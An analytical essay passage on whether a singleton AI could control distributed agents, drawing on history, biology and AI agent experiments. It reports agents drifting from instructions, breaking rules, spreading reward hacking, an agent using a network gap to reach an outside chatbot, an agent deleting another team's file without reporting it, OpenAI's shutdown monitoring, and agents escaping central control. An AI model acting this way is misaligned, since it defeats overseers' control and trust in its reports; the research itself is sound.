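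Control by headquarters works better than leaving decisions to division managers when the managers are strongly biased towards their own divisions and the need for coordination is large. Alfred Sloan's General Motors instead left its divisions in control and had their engineers exchange ideas in a committee.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to an AI and its agents. Messages in the model are free and instant, so it leaves out physical delay. If the managers cared equally about both divisions, they would have no reason to exaggerate, and either arrangement would lead to the same decisions. The result also assumes that headquarters cannot commit in advance to how it will use its information. Alonso and colleagues note that centralisation is never the worse choice in models where it can. A central AI might be able to commit itself through its own code, or to read its agents' memories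 instead of relying on their reports. It would then lose this reason to delegate, and its remaining reason would be that information reaches it late.

### What happened when trading became automatic

Financial markets offer a rough test of whether a slow centre can control fast agents. Trading programs act within milliseconds, while the firms that own them and the regulators who supervise them take minutes or longer to respond.

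On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

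At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9% on the day, and it regained most of that loss within about 20 minutes. This became known as the Flash Crash. The futures exchange's computers had stopped the fall in futures by pausing trading for five seconds, under a rule that didn't require anyone to understand what was happening. People still dispute what was to blame for the crash. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed to it.

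In terms of the worked example, the fund's program and the high-frequency traders had together pushed *a* above 1, and the pause brought it back down. Each program did what its owners had designed it to do, with no change in its goal, and the harm came from how the programs interacted.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its technicians had installed new software on seven of eight servers. A new type of order activated old code on the eighth, which kept sending orders when it should have stopped. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to all eight. Knight's centre was slow mainly because its staff did not understand the problem, rather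 than because of distance, so a faster signal would only have delivered their mistaken fix sooner.

Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for smaller events of this kind in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for runs of at least ten price moves in the same direction that totalled more than 0.8% and took less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes. These became much more frequent at durations below about one second, which they attributed to a change from a market of humans and machines to one of machines alone. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) had proposed a different cause for many such events: US trading rules let a single large order sweep through all the offers on one exchange. Under either explanation, the events ended before a person could have intervened.

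Regulators responded mainly with rules that took people months to settle but that computers at brokers and exchanges could apply instantly. A rule that took effect in 2011 made brokers check orders automatically before sending them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later penalised Knight for inadequate checks. From 2013, US exchanges kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. All trading stops if the whole market falls by a larger amount.

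The limits also created a problem. On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 securities. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while trading in some of its shares was paused, and some funds sold for far less than the value of the shares they held. Each pause made sense for its own security, but together the pauses deprived traders of the prices they needed to value other securities.

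### Bosses who think faster

The centre need not be slower than its agents. In Hanson's society of brain emulations, bosses think faster than their workers. A company with 256 workers, and one manager for every four people at each level, needs 85 managers. Since an emulation's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, one manager running 85 times faster could do all 85 jobs for roughly the same money, without needing meetings between managers. Hanson suggests that one very fast emulation might fill the top thousand or more posts in a large organisation.

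Such a boss would find long-distance conversation more tiresome. Hanson's limit of 15 km for easy conversation at a speed-up of 1,000 shrinks to about 180 metres at 85,000. But signals still take the same time to arrive, so thinking faster never makes a centre worse at controlling a distant port. It makes the centre better at this whenever deciding takes up a large part of the total delay.

At present that part is very large. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards for its most advanced models, including a central system that tracks the models at work on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. That is about 175 times as long as a signal takes to travel to the far side of the Earth and back. At 750 tokens per second, the top speed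 reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model could write about 26,000 tokens in 35 seconds.

The delay comes from caching, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The system stores the results of its checks on whether a model has permission to run, so withdrawing permission doesn't take effect immediately. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If the central system fails, the models' output stops too. In database terms, OpenAI has chosen consistency over availability when the central system fails, and has accepted a few seconds of inconsistency the rest of the time.

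People take much longer than the machinery. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would barely shorten a similar case unless the decision also became faster. AI reviewers could speed it up, but the centre would then depend on their judgement, and a quick but mistaken remedy can do harm, as it did at Knight.

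### How far delay supports the argument

The first two steps of the argument from local agents hold for disturbances that grow quickly and arrive without warning, because someone or something on the spot has to deal with them. Much of a world government's work is slower, and a delay of 0.2 seconds gives a centre on Earth little reason to hand that work to local agents. But a problem on Mars that doubles every minute grows at least 64-fold before an answer can come back from Earth.

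The argument that agents with local discretion must also learn is weaker. Price bands, quotas and reflexes all give local machinery authority to act without requiring it to learn. They fail when a disturbance is both fast and unlike anything their designers planned for, and an intelligent opponent would try to create such disturbances. An agent that can cope with such an opponent probably has to learn on the spot, and a central AI with serious rivals would need many such agents.

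## What do companies, armies and living bodies show about agents far from the centre?

Long before computers, trading companies and navies sent out agents who had to learn on the spot and deal with clever opponents, and whose orders took weeks or months to arrive. Both sides of the dispute over singletons cite how these agents behaved. They also cite insect colonies and the cells of the body, where many separate living things have to work as one.

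### Companies whose letters took months

The English East India Company sent ships to Asia from 1601 until the 1830s. In Asia, its captains were six to eight months' sailing from London, so years could pass between a report of misconduct and a punishment. The directors had to judge their employees largely by news that those employees brought home. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, reconstructed 4,572 of the company's voyages from logs, journals and ledgers. They found that captains took advantage of their freedom and traded for themselves.

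The directors wanted ships to load up and come straight back. From 1680 the company left trade between Asian ports to private individuals, and many captains kept the company's ships in Asia longer to profit from it. The company leased its ships and paid extra for late returns, and these fees probably took up to 36% of the profits in some seasons. It made officers swear an oath and put up a bond of hundreds of pounds. Edward Barlow, a first mate who later traded privately himself, wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how well people had kept the oath.

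The company still gained from this disobedience in the long run. The captains linked Asian markets that had had little contact, which gave the company better price information and more places to buy. The directors had not planned this and complained about late ships throughout.

The Dutch East India Company tried to control its agents more tightly through a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. Erikson and Bearman, drawing on work by the sociologist Julia Adams, report that officials there protected their existing income, failed to pursue direct trade with China and became corrupt themselves. Dutch control weakened further when the English company's growth gave Dutch employees more ways to send private money home. A singleton's agents would have no outside rival to turn to.

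In the later eighteenth century the English East India Company brought its captains under control, although letters took almost as long as before. Its conquests in India from 1757 gave it more resources and authority, and competition from other merchants made private trade less profitable. In the 1780s it also reformed the sale of captaincies, which had let ship owners decide who commanded. Slow letters therefore cannot have been the only reason for the earlier disorder.

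Hejeebu's *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (2005) argues that private trade helped make the company's contracts work. A dismissed employee lost the chance to trade on his own account, which mattered more to him than his salary or his bond. Wezel and Ruef, in *Agents with Principles* (2017), studied more than half a million Dutch East India Company seafarers. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company kept private trade subordinate to its hierarchy, but social bonds worked better when it gave private trade priority.

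The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now Canada, may have had more success. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, describe how it combined employment contracts and control systems with a social structure that suited its aims. For example, it recruited many of its men from the Orkney Islands. *Managing the Manager* (1993) fitted an economic model to the company's records and concluded that it controlled its managers. *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies* disputes this, finding that agents of both the Hudson's Bay and East India companies largely served themselves and only sometimes followed company goals. Records cannot easily settle this, because a manager who hid his cheating well would have left little trace.

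These two companies are also unusual because they lasted for centuries. Trouble with distant employees helped ruin most overseas trading companies. The Royal African Company, which traded in gold and enslaved people, received its charter two years after the Hudson's Bay Company. Its directors knew their agents could easily trade for themselves, but they could not prevent it, and the company failed.

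The cheating captains needed the East India Company's ships, warehouses and trading rights, so they had good reason to keep it in business, and none of them was trying to replace it. The company treated its own superior in much the same way. It often reported a crew of 99 to avoid the extra fees for crews of more than 100, and a tonnage of 499 to avoid having to carry a chaplain, which was required on ships over 500 tons.

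The telegraph later cut the delay in news across the Atlantic from more than a week to about a day. The economist Claudia Steinwender found that American cotton exporters then matched their shipments more closely to British demand. This is good evidence that acting on old news leads to worse decisions, but it shows little about whether distant agents are loyal.

### How the Royal Navy made captains fight

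A naval captain under sail often had more to gain from avoiding a battle than from fighting one. Capturing merchant ships could make him rich, while in battle he stood exposed on a raised, open deck. He could also blame the wind if he arrived late. At Trafalgar in 1805, a third of the French fleet never engaged.

The economist Douglas Allen argues in *The British Navy Rules* that Britain won so often because its rules made shirking difficult. Arjun describes several of these rules in a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. The navy had more officers than posts at sea and kept the spare ones on half pay, so it could easily replace a disappointing captain. A captain could not remove his lieutenants or master, who kept separate logs that his superiors could compare. Under the Articles of War, failing to engage an enemy of similar size was punishable by death. In 1757 the navy shot Admiral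 John Byng for not doing his utmost against the French at Menorca.

British captains also tried to attack from upwind. This could put their lower gun ports under water, but a square-rigged ship in that position could hardly sail anywhere except towards the enemy. The French preferred to stay downwind, where it was easier to escape. According to the argument from local agents, tight restrictions make agents worse at their jobs. If Allen is right, Britain accepted this disadvantage and still benefited overall.

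In the wars of 1793 to 1815, Britain captured or destroyed about five ships for each one it lost. Among the largest warships, the ratio was 30 to one. The navy's rules may have helped, but Britain also had more experienced sailors to draw on, and its blockades kept French crews in port, where they got little practice. O'Brien and Duran question whether incentives, seamanship and bravery come close to explaining the success of a navy that had become the world's largest by 1815.

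Farrell (2005), in *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, objects that many naval customs served powerful insiders, such as the dockyard officials who expected payment for prompt repairs. He sees the rules as a bargain among self-interested people rather than an efficient design. Allen replies that his own theory also explains why private warships lacked these rules, why the army sold commissions while the navy did not, and why the system ended in the nineteenth century, after steam engines had made it harder to blame the wind for failures.

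Comparing officers within the navy avoids some of these difficulties. *Encouraging Others* used 963 courts martial to show that captains fought much better after a court convicted an officer related to them. Those who still had other important connections improved little, which suggests that the others fought harder because they had lost their protection. But Voth and Xu's *Patronage for Productivity*, which studied more than 5,800 officers, found that those promoted with family ties outperformed those without them. The results varied by admiral, so discretion produced both good and bad appointments.

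### Orders that state an aim

Before Trafalgar, Horatio Nelson explained his plan to his captains and told them that a captain who could not see the signals could not go very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. Armies now call this approach *mission command*, in which a commander states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

The evidence that mission command wins battles is thin, though many soldiers believe it does. The military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated that German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted casualties on British and American forces at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered. Admirers often credit mission command, which the German army had practised for generations. But Germany lost the war, the armies also differed in training and experience, and other historians dispute Dupuy's figures.

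Mission command depends on shared training, because a commander has to know roughly what a subordinate will do when the plan fails. German officers gained this understanding of one another through years of common schooling and war games. Copies of a single AI would start with much of it.

Strict obedience can be dangerous too. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* discusses a history in which Andrew Gordon describes how the Victorian navy became so centralised and obedient that its commanders might carry out insane orders. In 1893 Admiral George Tryon ordered two columns of warships to turn towards each other with too little room between them. His second-in-command hesitated, then obeyed, and his ship rammed and sank Tryon's, killing 358 men, including Tryon.

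Some distant commanders have been strong enough to overthrow the centre. In AD 69, Roman legions on the Rhine and then in the East proclaimed their own commanders emperor, and each man in turn took power in Rome. The empire changed rulers but did not break up. Similarly, a local agent could overthrow an AI that ruled the world and take over its machinery, and the result would still be a singleton.

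### Ants, bees and tumours

Some people who think a singleton could last point to ants, whose colonies seem to have little trouble with disloyal agents, and blame human disloyalty on evolved self-interest. Their opponents cite as counterexamples cancer and reports that honeybees favour their closest relatives when choosing which larvae to raise as queens. The bee example is weak, because later genetic studies found little or no such favouritism.

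Ants do not show that agents will obey a ruler, because the queen lays eggs and gives no orders. Workers can also have interests of their own. Male ants, bees and wasps hatch from unfertilised eggs, so in many species a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Biologists measure *relatedness* as, roughly, the share of genes that two animals have in common by descent. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, and to the queen's son 1/4. If the queen has mated equally with *n* unrelated males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

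1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

If a honeybee queen mates with only one male, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8. Her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, so she has no genetic reason to prefer them. If the queen mates with more than two males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons falls below 1/4, and she gains genetically by destroying their eggs. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and workers do eat one another's eggs. Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony, but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

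Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. In species where workers policed one another's eggs more effectively, fewer workers tried to lay eggs, even though they tended to be less closely related. Enforcement explained their restraint better than kinship did. So even if a distant centre cannot correct its agents in time, their neighbours can.

Policing can also fail badly. Workers of South Africa's Cape honeybee can produce daughters without mating, and around 1990 one of them founded a line that invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. Her descendants are almost exact genetic copies of her, but this has not made them loyal to the colonies they live in. They do little work and lay eggs that escape the hosts' policing, and the colony eventually dies.

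Cancer supports the argument from local agents better, because the cells of a body start with the same genes. Copying errors build up as cells divide, and a cell whose errors make it multiply faster leaves more descendants. A cell line usually needs several such changes before it becomes dangerous. Healthy cells repair their DNA or kill themselves if the damage is too great, and immune cells destroy some abnormal cells. Even so, about four in ten Americans develop cancer, mostly late in life.

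Larger animals have more cells that could become cancerous, but they do not always get more cancer. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues (2015) estimated that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people. Elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps damaged cells self-destruct, while humans have one. After radiation, elephant white blood cells self-destructed about twice as often as human ones. Large animals have therefore evolved ways to control far more cells.

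Copying errors are the main source of variation in cancer, and software can be copied with almost none. Agents that learn would still change, but a harmful change learned by one agent would spread like a tumour only if that agent could multiply or pass the change to others.

### What is different about AI agents

The directors of the East India Company hired people who already had families, debts and ambitions. They could not read a captain's memory, restore him to who he had been five years earlier or send copies of a trusted captain to every port. Death rates of 15% to 20% per sailing season meant strangers kept replacing the people the directors knew. A central AI could copy, inspect and reset its agents, although it might not understand everything it found inside them. It could also try to build them without private interests.

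These differences make human history a poor guide to how often AI agents would become disloyal. Some old remedies might also stop working. The company's employees feared dismissal because they wanted the fortune their posts could bring, but an AI agent might want nothing that its controller could take away.

Copying also removes a safeguard that a mixed workforce provides. The navy could learn something by comparing a lieutenant's log with a master's because the two officers were unlikely to make the same mistake or invent the same lie, whereas two copies of one AI might. A training fault that led one port agent to hoard grain could lead them all to hoard it at once, and perhaps none would see anything to report. Most captains cheated separately and for their own benefit, and one cheating alone could not threaten the East India Company, but thousands of agents with the same fault might together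 be strong enough to escape a central AI's control.

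## Do today's AI agents drift apart or stay alike?

Experiments on today's AI agents can test both the fear that agents will drift away from their instructions and from one another, and the fear that they will all go wrong together. Most of these agents are language models that work in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what it has done so far, takes an action such as buying a share or editing a file, reads the result and repeats. Many agents can run on copies of one model, so researchers can start with identical agents, give them different experiences and measure how much they diverge.

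### Keeping to a goal under pressure

An agent's behaviour can change even if its model stays fixed, because the record it reads keeps growing. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent was given a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the top of the record. The agent then received emails and news stories that encouraged it to pursue profit, but none ordered it to change its goal. Other runs swapped the two goals.

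The drift score measured how much pressure reduced the share of its money that an agent put into suitable stocks. An agent that invested 80% of its money suitably without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran four models from 2024 with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Adding a firm reminder that this was the agent's only goal lowered the scores sharply.

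In a harder test, the experimenters told the agent to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had spent 64 steps seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps. When the experimenters added pressure to the same test and asked GPT-4o mini at the end what its goal was, it usually named the wrong one.

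Arike and colleagues also tested what causes drift. Padding the record with one repeated token produced little drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, agents became more likely to fail as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that agents copy what they appear to have been doing, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the agents drifted by falling into a habit and did not need to acquire a new goal.

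Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then gave these models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and had them continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered consistently in every version of the fund test. Several others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. In a second simulation, where the agent ordered the queue in an emergency room, most models recovered well.

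Another of these experiments tested something like a change in central policy. After the models had sought profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt, unannounced, to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit. Those two were still following the withdrawn order, which would be hard to tell from rebellion at a distance.

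Training is the most likely source of goal divergence in today's agents. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 tasks and a standing rule, such as to skip repeated security checks for speed, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule to skip checks in all ten runs. It seldom broke the opposite rule, which required the checks, when the comments argued for speed.

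GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also abandoned an instruction to leave users' names in the data, while Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned an instruction to remove them. This is limited evidence, from three models and a handful of contrived choices, but it comes closer to divergence in goals than the fund experiments do. As they worked, the agents began to act on a preference they already had. Copies of one model would presumably share that preference, so they could all diverge from the central policy in the same way.

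Division of labour can have a similar effect. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift* in a team of agents as an agent putting its own role ahead of the overall task. A common example is a checking agent that rejects good answers because its job is to let through only answers beyond doubt. It resembles the port agent that tries to keep warehouses full while cities go hungry.

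These runs are short compared with the working life of a port. The fund experiments went a little beyond 100,000 tokens. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had models manage a simulated vending machine over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Even capable models collapsed in some runs, for instance after they misread a delivery schedule. Such an agent does harm because it can no longer pursue any goal well, and for the same reason it is unlikely to rival the centre.

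### Agents that keep what they learn

In the fund experiments, the agent lost whatever it had learned once the run ended. Some newer agents keep notes between tasks and rewrite their own instructions and tools, though the model's parameters stay fixed. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents of this kind with otherwise identical agents that could not change themselves. Each agent was the personal assistant of a fictional user, with access to the user's email, calendar, health records and finances. It first did five tasks it could learn from. The experimenters then switched learning off and gave it five more tasks that it could complete safely or unsafely.

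The learning agents completed 47% of these later tasks, and their twins completed 36%. But in 316 of 720 tests, the learning agent did something unsafe that Das and colleagues traced to what it had learned, while its twin never did. One agent had built a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The experimenters searched for tasks on which the learning agent would fail and its twin would not, so 316 out of 720 is not a normal failure rate. Across all the safety tasks they tried during the search, which give a fairer comparison, the learning agents failed in 32% of attempts and the twins in 24%. Users gave ordinary feedback throughout and nobody tried to corrupt the agents, so this is drift in the strict sense.

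Stored experience alone can make an agent behave unsafely. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that several models produced unsafe results on a test only when they could consult records of past successes and failures. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that experience after deployment could easily override what a model had learned in alignment training. These results support the claim in the argument from local agents that learning changes behaviour, sometimes in ways sharply at odds with the central policy. They do not establish the further claim that learning changes an agent's ultimate goals.

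Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, put 50 agents into a small social network with no task to do. All ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, but each had a written persona and kept its own memories. In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and later gave its memories to 20 of the others. On average, this moved the recipients' scores on a battery of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than swapping the personas did. When two agents exchanged memories while the simulation was running, each began to act like the other from its next turn.

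Copies of one model can therefore come to behave like different individuals, though all 20 transplants used the same extreme donor. The differences were also partly predictable. Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 measures of its social life were similar across the runs. Some pairs of agents became regular contacts in more runs than chance or their general sociability would explain. A centre that simulated its agents first might predict some of the ways they would diverge, as long as the simulation matched the place where they worked.

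### Two learners and one number

Agents can also learn by changing the model's parameters. In *distributed training*, several groups of machines each train a copy of a model on their own data and periodically combine the results. A very small example shows how far apart the copies can move before the groups combine them.

Suppose two learners at different ports share one number, *x*, the fraction of grain to keep in reserve. Based on their data, learner 1's target is 0 and learner 2's is 1. Each learner's penalty is *c*/2 times the squared distance between *x* and its target, where the curvature *c* measures how steeply the penalty rises. If *c* is 1 for learner 1 and 4 for learner 2, the total penalty is lowest when *x* is 0.80, which is closer to the target of the learner whose penalty rises more steeply.

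At each step, a learner moves *x* by 0.1 × *c* × (target − *x*). Learner 1 therefore covers 10% of the remaining distance to 0, and learner 2 covers 40% of the remaining distance to 1. After *K* steps they average their two values and both start again from the average. Over many rounds, the shared value settles at

(1 − 0.6^*K*)/(2 − 0.9^*K* − 0.6^*K*).

| Steps between averages (*K*) | Shared value settles at | Gap just before averaging |
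|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With *K* = 1, learner 1 moves from 0.80 to 0.72, learner 2 moves to 0.88, and the average is 0.80 again. With *K* = 10, both start from 0.60. Learner 1 falls to 0.21 while learner 2 climbs almost to 1. The gap between them is larger, and the compromise is worse. Both learners get close to their targets before averaging, so the average no longer reflects how much more the result matters for learner 2.

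Isolation lets the learners drift apart, but the gap can never exceed 1, the distance between their targets, because each learner stops when it reaches its own target. If both ports had the same target, no gap would open however rarely they communicated. The gap could grow without limit only if the targets kept moving apart.

Engineers met this problem when they began to train models across many phones or hospitals that each kept their own data. In 2020, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called SCAFFOLD. Each learner estimates how its own pull differs from the average pull and subtracts the difference from its steps. In the example, this brings the shared value to 0.80 for any *K*, after which the learners stop moving apart.

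Large language models train well even when the machines training them rarely communicate. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a model on eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, and it performed as well as one trained with constant communication. The method also worked well when the groups had different kinds of data. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that, at 4 and 10 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary training while cutting communication more than a hundredfold.

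Part of the difference is probably that one number cannot satisfy both ports in the example, while a model with billions of parameters can often learn from two kinds of data without sacrificing either. A central AI could therefore let distant agents learn on their own and occasionally combine their lessons, without needing fast signals. But these studies measured how well a model predicts text, which might not reveal a change in its goals. The copies also returned to a common version after every round, and agents that never did so would have nothing to bring them back together.

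### Habits that pass between agents

Agents can become more alike without any centre to average them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Science Advances, 2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and asked both to pick a name from a list. The pair won points for picking the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, whole populations settled on a single name. They also developed shared preferences for certain names, although agents tested individually showed no such preferences.

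No one chose the winning name, so this is also drift, but here it led the agents to all use the same name. Two populations that never met might settle on different names, as countries have settled on driving on different sides of the road. Agents in both populations would still have the same goal of matching their partners.

Agents can also pick up worse habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* meant cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

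Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat only partly prevented further cheating, as 34% of the agents that saw the rejection still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems. On a problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

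These experiments are some of the best support for the argument from local agents, because the agents moved away from what their employer wanted faster than rejection could stop them. Vaid's agents departed from the policy by copying one another, and copying could also spread a fault to thousands of agents in places that otherwise have little in common. It is less clear that the agents had new goals, because the experiment rewarded them partly for passing the check, and cheating is a quick way to pass.

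The largest population of agents outside a laboratory has been on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. It looked at how activity and popularity were distributed, how discussions branched and how attention faded, and found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities.

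Moltbook provides little evidence about whether agents would diverge from a central policy, since its agents had many owners and no common policy. It is also unclear how much of the site's content the agents produced on their own. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which found access keys in an exposed database and called Moltbook a social network that "any human can control".

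### Different models, same mistakes

Even models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

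*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula gives the cost of this. If *N* forecasters make errors of similar size and every pair has correlation *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

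*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a million models would be worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters, and a very large crowd is worth five.

Copies of one model should be even more alike. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a theoretical account of such populations, compares them to voltmeters from one factory. Averaging many readings removes the random noise, but not any error from the factory's calibration, because all the voltmeters share it.

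*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found more overlap between models that share a developer or a basic design. Some of this similarity may arise only because certain wrong answers are nearly right, which makes any good model likely to choose them. Whatever the cause, agents on different continents would often make the same mistake if they had the same information, so their actions would diverge mainly when their information differed. This similarity does not guarantee that either agent is loyal.

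Agents differ far more in conduct than these tests of knowledge suggest. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of its 25 scenarios, in which an agent told to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

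No developer has removed the fault entirely, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. But the worst model's rate was nearly eighty times the best model's, so a shared tendency can be much stronger in some models than in others. Gray Swan measured behaviour, so its rates cannot show whether these models have different goals or only different habits.

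The rates also compare different models, so they can't show that copies of one model would grow apart. They are more relevant to a multipolar world, where AIs would come from many developers. A singleton would face the same differences if it replaced its agents with newer models. For example, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although both came out within three months of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

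## What could keep distributed agents to one purpose?

The experiments on today's agents show how they change when nobody tries very hard to prevent it. A power that meant to rule for a very long time would try much harder. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that such a power could achieve *lock-in*, a state in which certain goals or institutions stay fixed for a very long time.

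They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. If they are right, a ruler could solve the problem of drift by spending some resources on it, so drift would not cause every singleton to fail.

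### Goals stored in minds

Written rules don't cover every case. The Bible, for example, records too little of its writers' thinking for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a goal in a mind that can answer questions. This could be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing with the founders how the goal applies to awkward cases. When a new case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

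If an AI ran the world's food supply, the goal "keep every city fed at the lowest cost" would not determine whether to ration one city now to spare another a small risk of famine later. A stored mind could decide. Each ruling would come from a fresh copy of that mind, so ruling on a thousand difficult cases would not change it.

Because such a mind is a digital file, the institution could keep identical copies all over the world and replace any that an earthquake or a careless technician destroyed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase the goal.

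### Voting out errors

Hardware occasionally flips a bit, and over millions of years rare faults would add up. The simplest protection is to run several copies and go with the majority. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong when at least two fail together:

3 × 0.01^2 × 0.99 + 0.01^3 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

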